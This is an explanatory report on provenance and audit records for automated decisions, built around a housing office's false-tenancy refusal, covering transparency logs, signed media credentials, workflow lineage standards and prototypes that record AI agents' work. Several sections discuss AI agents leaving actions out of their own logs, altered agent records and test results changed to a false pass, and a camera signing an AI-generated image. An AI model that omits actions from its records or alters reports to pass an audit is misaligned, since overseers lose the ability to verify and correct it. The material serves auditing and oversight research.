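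A dishonest office could even get timestamps for two versions of its log and produce whichever suits it. Public append-only logs make this harder, because everyone with access sees the same sequence of entries. Certificate Transparency already uses such logs for the certificates that identify websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, generalized the idea in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe three steps:

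1. An issuer signs a statement about some item.
2. A "transparency service" checks the signature and applies its published rules for what it accepts.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt.

Anyone can check a receipt offline, without the full log. In the standard's example, the log has eight entries and the receipt contains three fingerprints. A reader combines the statement's fingerprint with each of the three in turn, and checks the result against the fingerprint the service signed for the whole log. Because the entries form a tree, a receipt from a log with a million entries would need only about 20 fingerprints.

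The document is a Proposed Standard, the first level on the IETF's standards track, and its use cases all come from software supply chains. A decision record would probably fit the format, since the service doesn't need to interpret a statement's content. The office could also register only a fingerprint and keep the applicant's details private.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, and that registering a statement proves only who produced it. They advise readers not to accept a statement that has no receipt, because issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. That advice could work for refusal letters if the city made a refusal without a receipt invalid, because the applicant has the letter and a reason to check it. It wouldn't work for the caseworker's edit at 10:15, because nobody outside the office expects a receipt for it.

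### What signed media credentials establish

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for attaching signed provenance to photos, video, audio and documents. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file's origin and any edits, adds a fingerprint of the content, and signs the whole set. A viewer can check whether anyone has altered the file or the statements since, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA says these checks don't show whether the statements are true.

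The history may also have gaps. If someone crops a photo in a program that doesn't support the standard, the change isn't recorded, and whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for the crop. When someone combines several files, the software checks each file's credential and stores the result. Later readers usually can't repeat the check in full, because they don't have the original files. Anyone can remove the credential, although a watermark may help a reader find a stored copy of it.

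Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, and the signed picture passed validation, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). He had converted the picture into Nikon's raw file format and exploited a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon paused the signing service and said it would revoke every certificate issued so far. A Microsoft Research report, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), modeled 60 combinations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprint matching under attack. According to The Decoder, only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those relied on a valid credential, stored either in the file or outside it.

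If the housing office's scanner signed its output, a credential could show that nobody had edited a form after it was scanned, but not that the form belonged to this applicant.

### When a claim about approvals can be checked

Organizations often make broad claims about their records, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, worked out what it takes to check one. Their invented example is a firm with an AI agent (software in which an AI model plans steps and calls tools) that summarizes documents and emails them. They argue that nobody can check the claim until someone has fixed four things:

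- the policy and its version
- the actions and period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the AI agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the email is sent. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's fingerprint. The relevant records are the AI agent's log, the log of the server that issues grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

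The records *contradict* the claim if they show even one violation. They *support* it if they show that the auditor has every email in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

| Email | What the records show | Verdict on that email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree, and a person approved the grant before sending | Complied |
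| tx-23 | A user clicked "confirm" in the AI agent's chat window, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violated |
| tx-31 | The AI agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost that hour of the server's log | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from a shared account, but it isn't in the AI agent's signed log | Undecidable |

The second email alone contradicts the claim about March. The click doesn't count because P-7 requires a grant from the server, and only the AI agent's own software recorded the click.

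Zhao and colleagues then prove that some records can never support such a claim. They assume that the audited party (the AI agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their records. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

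Two different versions of March could produce the same log. In one, the AI agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent *c*, which had no grant, and left *c* out of its log. A rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both versions. "Supported" would be wrong if *c* went out, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains make no difference, because leaving out *c* changes none of the entries the agent did write.

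The same argument applies to approvals. If only the audited party recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it.

No improvement in signing can turn an organization's own log into proof that nothing is missing. The proof of this is short, and the result may seem obvious once stated, but it rules out a common selling point. Assuming that the audited party never invents actions is generous, but dropping that assumption would only add more possible histories, so the log still wouldn't prove completeness. The assumption that independent writers are always accurate matters more, since a faulty gateway could miss emails too. Zhao and colleagues present their conditions as necessary rather than sufficient, and they haven't tested the method on real records. *Record Sufficiency* relies on their result to argue that checks on a decision record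 can't establish its fidelity.

For the housing office, the equivalent claim might be "a manager approves every refusal". The case system's log alone can't support that claim. If a contractor prints and posts all the letters, its delivery log could show that 212 refusals went out in May, although the office recorded only 209 approvals. Even perfect records can't show what an approver understood, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

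### A second record outside the decider's control

The software that runs an AI agent usually writes the only record of the agent's work. Dai and colleagues examined 16 of these frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. They tested a second log on coding tools, kept outside the software and covering all messages to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. They then compared the two records. Anything only in the second log was an omission from the tool's own record, and anything only in the tool's record was an invention or a change.

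In the strictest test, the comparison rules were fixed before any of the records were made. The comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found real omissions in 15 of those 84, where a tool called SWE-agent had rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections.

Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect alterations. In another set of 115 altered records, groups of three human readers detected 37% by majority vote. One language model detected 85%, but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

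A second record improves fidelity only if its writer observed the event. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the tool's record. The message log therefore showed the false pass. The process log had the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. Likewise, if the housing office sends the print contractor a file marked "approved by manager", the contractor's stored copy adds no evidence that the manager approved it.

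Independence is a matter of degree. In the email example, the gateway and the grant server belong to the same firm as the AI agent, but other teams run them. An applicant might not accept another city department as independent. The model's provider could be a more independent source for checking the summary. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly.

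These tests used short tasks in a controlled environment, where all traffic had to pass through the second log. A housing office also relies on phone calls, paper files and conversations at the counter. If a caseworker turns someone away in person, no letter goes to the print contractor.

The technical demands look manageable. The second log had to hold about 1.1 times as much data as the records it checked, though the way the researchers stored it took up 2.8 times as much. Each record format needed its own short set of rules, which take work to get right. In an earlier test, 37 of 115 unaltered records were wrongly flagged when only the exceptions named in advance applied, and adding exceptions later cut that to one. Privacy may be a bigger problem for a housing office, since another organization would hold data about people in difficulty. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second log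 keep only the data needed to apply the decision rule. For example, the contractor needs case numbers and dates to count refusals, but not medical reports.

### When several organizations hold parts of the chain

The record of the housing refusal is already split between the register agency, the model's supplier, the office and perhaps the print contractor. This makes it harder for any one of them to alter the whole record alone, but someone has to combine the parts. Singh and colleagues expect each organization to keep its own provenance data because there is so much of it and it is sensitive. The organizations then have to agree on how to match their records, who may search them and how long to keep them. If the supplier deletes its copies after 30 days and the appeal takes four months, there will be no outside copy left to check the office's copy of the summary against.

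Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organizations exchange signed pointers instead of raw logs. With each tenancy entry, the register agency could send the office a signed reference to its log and a fingerprint of the entry. An appeal panel with access to the agency's log could later confirm that the register showed a tenancy on 12 May, and the office would not need to see the rest of the log. The panel would still depend on the agency to keep the entry and open its log. Alternatively, a neutral party could run one shared log. This would make searching easier, but the organizations would have to agree on who that party is and what it may see. The researchers' prototype is a single log file, so it doesn't test either arrangement.

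Incentives are harder to fix. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance can help an organization prove it did nothing wrong. A supplier therefore has much more reason to produce its copy if the summary was accurate than if the model invented the tenancy. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report a lost log as a record-keeping failure, but not as proof of a violation. They don't say who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. Unless a contract or law assigns it to the organization that should have kept the record, the applicant will probably bear it.

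## Workflow and data lineage systems in use

Many organizations already run software that routinely records provenance. Laboratory workflow systems record how they produced each result, data-engineering tools record which tables fed which reports, and an operating system can record which programs opened which files. From such records, the housing office could learn a good deal about how the false tenancy reached the summary, but not why the manager approved the refusal.

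### The planned workflow and the trace of a run

Suppose the housing office produces its summaries with one of the workflow systems that laboratories use. The system collects the case file, converts scanned pages to text, sends the text to the language model and saves the summary. It can keep two records. The planned workflow, which researchers call prospective provenance, lists the steps and how they connect. The trace, which they call retrospective provenance, lists what happened in a single run, including the files, settings, times and errors.

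The office would want both the plan and the trace. If the conversion step failed on one page, the plan would show that the page should have reached the model, and the trace would show that it didn't. If that page was the notice ending the tenancy in March, its absence probably caused the office's error.

PROV mainly covers the trace, the record of what was executed. It can name a plan but has no terms for the steps inside one. *Provenance for Lattice QCD workflows* (2023), which deals with particle-physics calculations, points out that PROV therefore can't be used directly to answer questions about the planned workflow. ProvONE extends PROV with terms for describing a workflow as programs whose input and output ports are joined by channels. It also links each execution to the program that was run.

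ProvONE is one of several competing extensions of PROV. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023) write in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* that these extensions don't work together directly and that typically only one workflow system supports each. Only one program supported CWLProv, a related format, when they wrote. They suspect that it required more step-by-step detail than most developers could easily supply.

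Their own format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, asks for less. A crate is a folder of data with one file that describes everything in it. Most of the terms come from Schema.org, a general vocabulary for describing things on the web, and the team publishes a mapping to PROV. Developers can choose from three levels of detail:

| Profile | What it records | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Programs that somebody ran, with or without a workflow system | A clerk converts a scan, then runs the summarizer by hand |
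| Workflow Run Crate | A planned workflow and one run of it as a whole | Case file in, summary out |
| Provenance Run Crate | The same, plus each step and intermediate result | The converted text of every page as well |

The first profile suits offices best because it doesn't require a plan. In one example, a user extracts the first ten lines of a file and then sorts them with a second command. No plan links the two commands, but the output of the first is the input of the second, so a reader can reconstruct the chain.

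Six workflow systems and a conversion tool supported the format. The team tested it by running the same workflow, which looks for cancer in images of prostate tissue, on two systems. The resulting crates were nearly identical, and the team could rerun both computations from them. This is good evidence that systems can exchange traces, although both used the same workflow language.

The difficulties developers reported are more relevant to an office. Autosubmit, which runs climate experiments, doesn't track what each job reads and writes, so users have to enter the inputs and outputs themselves. COMPSs, a system for supercomputers, builds its workflow during the run, so no plan exists beforehand. Casework is similar, because what a caseworker does next depends on what they have just found.

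### Jobs, runs and datasets in OpenLineage

Companies instead need to track data as it moves between databases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls OpenLineage the dominant open standard for this.

OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines three core objects. A job is a defined piece of work, such as a script that copies the tenancy register every night. A run is one execution of a job. A dataset is usually a table, a file or a directory. When a run starts or finishes, the software sends a message identifying the job and run and listing the datasets read and written. A server combines messages from many tools into one graph.

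Extra metadata goes into blocks called facets. A facet can hold the version of the source code, the database query, an error message or the number of rows written. If the nightly copy of the register normally has 80,000 rows, a count of 40,000 would mean the copy was probably incomplete.

Large vendors exchange these messages. Google Cloud's *OpenLineage mapping* explains how its catalogue takes them in, and Presto's *From Tables to Transformations* (2026) describes how Presto, a query engine, now sends them with details of individual columns. Column-level lineage works like this. Suppose the housing office builds a table of current tenancies:

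```
INSERT INTO current_tenancies (applicant_id, address)
SELECT person_id, address
FROM tenancy_register
WHERE end_date IS NULL;
```

OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* distinguishes direct from indirect influence. Here the two new columns come directly from `person_id` and `address`. The `end_date` column has an indirect influence because it filters which tenancies appear in the new table, although none of its values are copied there. If the register agency never entered the March end date, this query treats the old tenancy as current.

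Software can extract these links from the query, so nobody has to write them down. For Spark, a widely used data-processing engine, OpenLineage goes through the query's plan and treats each join, filter, sort and grouping as an influence on every output column. The result is the same for all rows, so it shows that the end date matters for every applicant but not that this applicant's was blank. The witness sets used in database research would at least identify the register entry.

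### Why few firms use PROV itself

The two models overlap enough for a rough translation, though this one comes from neither standard:

| OpenLineage | PROV | What the translation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Activity | Nothing more |
| Job | Plan | A link from the run to its plan |
| Input or output dataset | Entity that the run used or generated | An identifier for each version |
| Facet | Attributes | Agreement on what they mean |

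OpenLineage names a dataset after its location and records a version only if the database or file store defines one. If the register table keeps the same name every night, a translated graph could show that the summarizer used the register but not which night's copy. OpenLineage also has no core object for people or organizations, so the graph would lack PROV agents unless somebody added them, and there would be no obvious place to record the manager's approval.

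Translating between the two forms is practical, though. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that exports the same lineage in both, so a firm doesn't have to choose one.

There is little direct evidence on why firms prefer formats other than PROV, but design is probably part of the reason. PROV defines what a statement means but doesn't specify when a program should send one. OpenLineage is primarily an interface for sending messages, modelled on a standard for monitoring software, with ready-made code in Java and Python. A firm whose query engine already supports OpenLineage mostly has to switch it on, whereas to use PROV it would have to write the capture code and agree on identifiers and roles.

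Many firms don't want a formal model. Galster and Dietrich (2023), in *Towards Understanding Provenance in Industry*, surveyed 24 technical leaders at different companies, seven in person and 17 by questionnaire. Regulators demanded provenance, but end users rarely did. The companies mostly kept it in informal documents that followed in-house standards, and regarded it as an overhead. The questions were about provenance in general, not PROV, and were put to leaders rather than the developers who would do the work. *Expressing FactDAG Provenance with PROV-O* also attributes the neglect of provenance in industry to overhead. PROV does have some industrial uses. The health-data standard FHIR, for example, bases its provenance records on it.

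### Capture from outside the application

Workflow systems and OpenLineage rely on disclosed capture, in which software reports its own activity. CamFlow, the best-known research system for observed capture, works inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, and CamFlow records those requests as a graph, whichever program made them.

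For the housing refusal, disclosed capture might produce one statement that the summarizer used the case file. Observed capture might show that process 4121 read 40 files, including fonts and settings, and wrote one. If the summarizer opened a stranger's form without reporting it, only observed capture would record this. But observed capture wouldn't show that one of the 40 files was a medical report, or that the program was summarizing anything.

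Observed capture also depends on where the recorder runs. If the caseworker uses the case system through a web browser, the kernel on the caseworker's computer handles only encrypted traffic to a server. The recorder would have to run on the server to record which documents the caseworker opened.

A malicious program can also deceive some recorders, although an intruder is far more likely than a caseworker to try this. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, explain that a program can ask for one file, then change the name after the recorder has read it but before the kernel acts on it. Of the 407 types of request in a recent Linux kernel, 282 take arguments that allow this trick. Recorders that hook into the kernel's later security checks resist it better.

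### What capture costs

The newest measurements come from the same study, in which Houssel and colleagues ran each open-source provenance system on its own virtual machine under Fedora 35, a version of Linux. The three workloads were making 50,000 web connections, writing 50,000 files of 512 kilobytes, and running a tiny program 50,000 times. They compared processor time with and without provenance capture, and estimated lost events by counting events whose true number they knew.

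| System | Extra processor time | Events lost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | 55% (web), 45% (files) | 95–96% in those two workloads, none in the third | Graphs of up to 610,000 edges |
| SPADE | 13.4% (tiny program) | 91–99% | Graphs |
| eAudit | 5.9% (web), 12% (files) | None | A stream of events, with no graph |

All four systems that built graphs, including two not in the table, lost at least 90% of events in most workloads. With that many gaps, a missing edge could mean either that nothing happened or that the recorder was overloaded. eAudit avoided losses partly by not building the graph itself. It still produced 4.1 million edges for the third workload, or about 82 each time a program printed a line of text.

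CamFlow's original paper, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), reported more encouraging results, with at most 11% overhead on Postmark, a file benchmark that Houssel and colleagues also used, with their own settings. CamFlow needs a modified kernel and nobody maintains it any more, so its age may account for some of the difference. The newer workloads are also much heavier than anything a caseworker would generate, so an office might lose far fewer events.

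Recording a narrower set of events adds less overhead. In a separate test on a 24-core machine, Houssel and colleagues recorded only one kind of event from one isolated service. The most efficient method added overhead of 0.69% for web connections, 7.89% for new files and 0.45% for starting programs. An office that only wanted to know which documents the summarizer opened could probably accept that.

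Disclosed capture also seems to add little processor time, at least in COMPSs, where earlier work found no significant slowdown, according to Leo and colleagues. Storage can still grow unnecessarily. By default, OpenLineage's Spark software repeats every indirect influence under every output column. In the documentation's example, a query with four output columns and two sorting columns gets eight such entries when two would be enough. OpenLineage calls this "very inefficient" in its documentation and recommends a different setting.

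*ProHunter* (2026) saves space when storing operating-system graphs by using a compact format for nodes with few edges and a larger format for the few nodes with many. In one security dataset, more than 99% of nodes had fewer than ten edges and could use the compact format.

### False dependencies

If the caseworker uses one program to open 12 files and save 5 in a session, a recorder in the operating system can log those reads and writes, but not which text went into which file. There are 12 × 5 = 60 possible derivations. If 8 are real, a system that records all 60 misses none of them, but only 13% of the derivations it records are correct.

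The proportion of false sources grows with each step back. On average, each saved file has 12 recorded sources, of which 1.6 are real. If each of those 12 came from a similar session, with no files in common, tracing back two steps would lead to 144 files, of which about 2.6, or less than 2%, would be real sources.

Disclosed capture can have the same problem. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, who work on OpenLineage, describes a job that makes table C from table A and table D from table B. OpenLineage's usual rule links every input to every output, which gives four links, two of them false. If the housing office summarized 12 files in one batch job and saved 5 summaries, the rule would produce the same 60 links as the operating system.

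OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* lets software name the sources of each output. The documentation for version 1.53.0 says that receiving software should not assume any further links between the inputs and outputs. The design is still experimental, and it helps only when the sending software knows the real links. PROV's inference rules do not add derivations between inputs and outputs.

Most research on this "dependency explosion" comes from computer security, where analysts trace an intruder's steps. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) describes graphs with more than a million edges and cites a survey in which technical managers wanted to see about 10 to 100.

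Checking the order of events removes some false links without removing true ones, because a saved file can't depend on something the caseworker opened later. If the five saves came after the caseworker had opened 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 files, only 36 derivations are possible, and 8 out of 36 is 22%.

Splitting a long session into smaller units of work removes more false links. BEEP, a 2013 system by Kyu Hyung Lee, Xiangyu Zhang and Dongyan Xu, does this for long-running programs, linking each output only to inputs from the same unit. If the caseworker's 12 files belonged to four applicants, with three files each, and each saved file concerned one applicant, the record would contain 15 possible derivations. If 8 were real, 53% of the recorded derivations would be correct. But this assumes that no information crosses between cases. If the false tenancy got into the recommendation because the caseworker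 pasted a sentence from another applicant's file, splitting by case would delete the link that explains the error.

Security researchers also filter out ordinary activity to leave only what looks like an attack. This makes sense for finding an intruder, but it doesn't help trace the housing error, which probably came from someone opening, editing and saving documents normally. Their work has made graphs smaller and easier to search, but they haven't found a low-overhead way to tell from outside a program which inputs ended up in which output. Following data through the program's memory can reveal more of these links, but it slows the program down a great deal.

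### Where lineage stops

In an ordinary day, a caseworker crosses several of the boundaries at which, as Singh and colleagues warned, data drops out of sight. Measurements of how much lineage disappears at each are scarce, but the way the systems work suggests what they would miss:

| Where the information goes | Disclosed capture would probably show | Observed capture would probably show |
|---|---|---|
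| A spreadsheet | An export from the case system | The spreadsheet program opened and saved a file, but not which cells changed |
| Copy and paste | Nothing, unless both programs report it | Both programs were running |
| An email | The message, if the mail system keeps records | The mail program contacted a server |
| A meeting | A calendar entry | Nothing |
| A supplier's system | The request and the reply | A connection to the supplier |

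Meetings are the hardest of these to record. If the manager tells the caseworker over coffee to be stricter about existing tenancies, that remark could affect fifty decisions without being recorded in any system.

Obuchowski and colleagues list some gaps of this kind in OpenLineage, such as data from an outside service or data that one job passes to another in memory. The new facets could also hold links documented by hand, so the housing office could record that a spreadsheet came from a particular export, if someone remembered to enter it.

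Tracing a decision through a supplier depends on access to the supplier's records as much as on technology. The Common Provenance Model, an extension of PROV, lets each organization describe its own part of an object's history and link it to the adjacent parts described by other organizations. Leo and colleagues demonstrate the model with their crates in a project that trains models to detect cancer. The housing office could use the same approach with the supplier of its language model, but only if the supplier agreed to keep and share its part of the record.

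### How far outsiders could trace X's feed

The audit of X by Bekavac and Mayer shows in detail what evidence remains when a company discloses part of its planned workflow but no traces of runs. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

Their method, which they call a backwards walk, has five steps:

1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed.
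2. Start from the code that assembles the user's timeline, and follow its connections to those components.
3. Check that the running system can actually reach each component, and set aside those it can't.
4. Follow every piece of information a component uses back to its source.
5. Classify the component, and record each source missing from the release as a dead end.

They used X's public statements to help decide where to look, but based their findings about the code on one archived version of it. They sorted components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect. The last column shows how many of their 13 dead ends fall into each class.

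| Class | What an outsider can inspect | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales a user's reputation from 0 to 100 | 0 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | How far to mark down posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | 3 |
| III. Interface only | The request and the kind of answer | Labels from Grok, X's language model | 6 |
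| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed | 4 |

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes by tracing how a paying user's reply reaches the feed of someone who doesn't follow that user. The code contains the rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old (class I). An outside model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies (class III). The system combines the predictions using weights that X sets elsewhere (class II). All 30 weights are zero in the published code, so it doesn't show which kinds of engagement X rewards. The code then reduces the score twice, to 0.5625 of its original value by default, but X may use other numbers. Later, a video carousel draws on a product missing from the release (class IV).

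The release includes code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer reaches, and that code refers to 36 settings the release doesn't define. Without the check in the third step of the method, these settings would have looked like further dead ends. Some would also have led to false conclusions, because the old code includes a rule that favoured verified authors. The housing office could make the same mistake by reading an old procedure manual as an account of what its staff do now.

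A component can also exist without affecting the outcome. Grok can label a post's political inclination, but according to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, but they found code, off by default, that can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received. They can't rule out that unreleased software uses the label or the logs.

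Bekavac and Mayer audited only what X released, so they can't say which parts run in production or with what settings. They did not analyze the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026.

X could easily remove some dead ends by publishing the values of its settings, which would make the class II components fully inspectable. Grok's labels are harder to trace because X generates them once per post and stores them, and running the model again on the same post might produce a different label. An auditor would therefore need the stored labels, even with access to the prompts and the model. The housing office would likewise need to keep each summary exactly as the model wrote it, because running the model again might produce one that omits the tenancy.

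## Prototypes that record the work of AI agents

So far, the housing office's model has had one fixed job, summarizing a case file. Suppose the office replaces it with an AI agent that chooses which documents to open, searches the tenancy register and drafts the recommendation. Nobody plans its steps in advance, and they may differ from one application to the next. If a false tenancy turns up in a draft, the office has to find out what the agent searched for, what it sent to the language model and what came back.

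Since 2025, researchers have built several prototypes that record the work of AI agents. Most of these researchers wrote at least part of their own tests, so the results are better evidence of what a record can hold than of how it would work in an office.

### The classes in PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents in scientific workflows. It takes some terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data.

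| Class | Kind of thing in PROV | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | PROV agent | The AI agent that drafts recommendations |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One use of a tool, such as a register search |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | One call to the language model |
| `AIModel` | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings |
| `Prompt` | Entity | The instructions and documents sent to the model |
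| `ResponseData` | Entity | The text that came back |
| `Task` | Activity | An ordinary step, such as converting a scan to text |
| `DomainData` | Entity | The case file, the register extract, the draft |

Each tool execution is associated with the AI agent that ran it and has a "was informed by" link to every model call it relied on. Each model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. Tool executions read and write the same kinds of data as ordinary tasks, so a single query can trace the draft back through the model call to a scanned form. Tasks also generate technical data, such as which machine ran them and how much processor time they used.

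PROV's communication relation links a tool execution to a model call, but it shows only that something passed from one to the other. The relations Souza and colleagues list do not include derivation, so if the office's code discarded the model's response and inserted a standard paragraph, the graph could look the same as if the draft had come from the model.

PROV-AGENT has no class for a human approval. People and organizations appear only at the top level, associated with a "campaign", a group of workflows. The housing office could add the manager's approval as a plain PROV activity, but it would have to define the type and the role itself. An earlier extension, PROV-DfA, covers human actions in workflows that people steer, and Souza and colleagues regard it as complementary to theirs.

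### How Flowcept captures a model call

The software behind PROV-AGENT is Flowcept, an open-source system for recording provenance while a workflow runs. A programmer has to add two things to the code of each tool. Adapted to the housing office, the paper's example would look roughly like this:

```
@mcp.tool()
@flowcept_agent_tool
def draft_recommendation(case_file, register_entry):
    prompt = get_prompt(case_file, register_entry)
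    llm = FlowceptLLM(ChatOpenAI(model="gpt-4o"))
    response = llm.invoke(prompt)
    return response
```

1. When the server that offers the tools starts, Flowcept creates an entry for the AI agent, with an identifier and a name.
2. The line `@flowcept_agent_tool` makes Flowcept record the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs, and link them to the AI agent.
3. `FlowceptLLM` wraps the model. It passes the prompt on and records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings.
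4. Flowcept links the tool execution to the model call and sends everything to a central service, which stores it in one database with the provenance of ordinary tasks.

This is disclosed capture, so it depends on the programmer. If the programmer forgets the wrapper, the database will show that the tool ran but not what the AI model received or returned. The first implementation also stores only the AI agent's identifier and name, although the data model allows for more, such as the versions of the agent's tools. If the office changed its register search in April, these records might not show which version ran in May.

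### The metal-printing demonstration

Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer as the printer lays it down. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the result of each possible setting for the next layer, and an analysis program scores the predictions. An AI agent then sends the scores to a language model, GPT-4o, and picks a setting. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through a print that may have thousands of layers.

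The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one. One of their five queries traces a decision back to the original sensor data, and another finds the prompt and response behind a surprising decision. The other three show the options and reasoning for a particular layer, follow a decision into later layers, and find where faulty data came from and how far it spread.

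The paper explains the path each query takes through the graph but doesn't report how long the queries took or how often a record was missing. The queries about errors also start from a decision that somebody has already identified as wrong, and in the housing office that person would probably be the applicant.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* proposes recording at least the model version, the input, the rule or threshold for choosing, and the resulting branch for each choice a model makes. PROV-AGENT can hold most of this, but it has no class for the rule. A rule given in the prompt, such as preferring the highest score, is stored within the prompt's text, so it would be hard to query for all decisions made under that rule.

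### Telemetry for model calls

An office that runs AI agents may already have telemetry, the measurements that engineers use to monitor running software. OpenTelemetry, an open standard, logs each operation and its timing as a span, and related spans form a trace. The project has been standardizing names for AI operations so that the same monitoring tools can read records from different suppliers.

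An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines eight operations. Four are ways of calling a model, including chat and text completion, and the rest are retrieving documents, running a tool, and creating or invoking an AI agent. A span for the housing summary might contain:

```
gen_ai.operation.name = "chat"
gen_ai.provider.name = "openai"
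gen_ai.response.model = "gpt-4-0613"
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 12400
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 310
```

This would help an engineer investigate a slow response or a large bill, but it would not help much with the false tenancy. The only fields the conventions always require are the operation and the provider, and software records the messages sent to the model only if someone opts in. Even the provider's name may be wrong, because many companies' models accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software may have no information about which company answered.

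None of the eight operations represents a person approving, editing or rejecting the output. OpenTelemetry has attributes for scoring a response, with labels such as "correct" or "not relevant", but a score doesn't show what anyone did with the text. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that a span for a call to another system need not identify the human goal or the delegated authority behind it. It cites work showing that different delegations can leave identical traces. For example, the trace of a letter being sent might be the same whether the manager or the caseworker had told the AI agent to send it.

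The conventions are also still changing. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) noted in November that they now covered workflows and MCP but still had the status "Development". In August, *NovaFabric* listed them as having no tagged releases, and the provider attribute already had a new name. Existing software is supposed to keep sending the old names by default, so an appeal panel comparing records from two systems might have to match old names to new ones.

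Suppliers of AI agents have their own formats, which Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, compared with OpenTelemetry's:

| Format | What it records |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents software | Spans for model output, tool calls, handoffs and safety checks, on by default |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | A trace with every response, made up of seven types of step |
| LangSmith | "Runs", each a single unit of work, grouped into traces |
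| Anthropic's tool use | Tool calls and results inside the message history, with no separate trace |
| MCP | Individual messages, which a reader has to piece together |

Solozobov took one example of each format, including OpenTelemetry's, and checked how much of a seven-part decision record someone could fill in from it. The examples supplied three to six of the seven parts (42.9% to 85.7%), and the AI agent's reasoning was the part most consistently missing. These results can't be used to rank the suppliers, because the six examples came with Solozobov's own software and were measured against Solozobov's own list. A company can also configure the same format to record more or less.

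### From rule engines to AI agents

A month earlier, Solozobov (2026) argued in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that decision records get harder to complete as systems move from fixed rules to AI agents. The paper compares four kinds of system on six parts of a record. A rating of "yes" means that the system produces the information during normal operation, and "partly" means that someone has to add logging or analysis.

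| Part of the record | Rule engine | Rules and machine learning | Machine learning with human review | Several AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the decision | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thresholds | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Signs of quality | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Overrides and escalations | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Timing and integrity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
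| Share rated "yes" | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

A rule engine's decisions are easy to record because its rules are already written down. If the office used a DMN table to refuse applications, it could keep the table and the inputs and rerun the decision. If it used several AI agents instead, one might split up the job, a second might search the register and a third might write the draft. Each agent would have only part of the context, and there might be no single moment when the decision was made.

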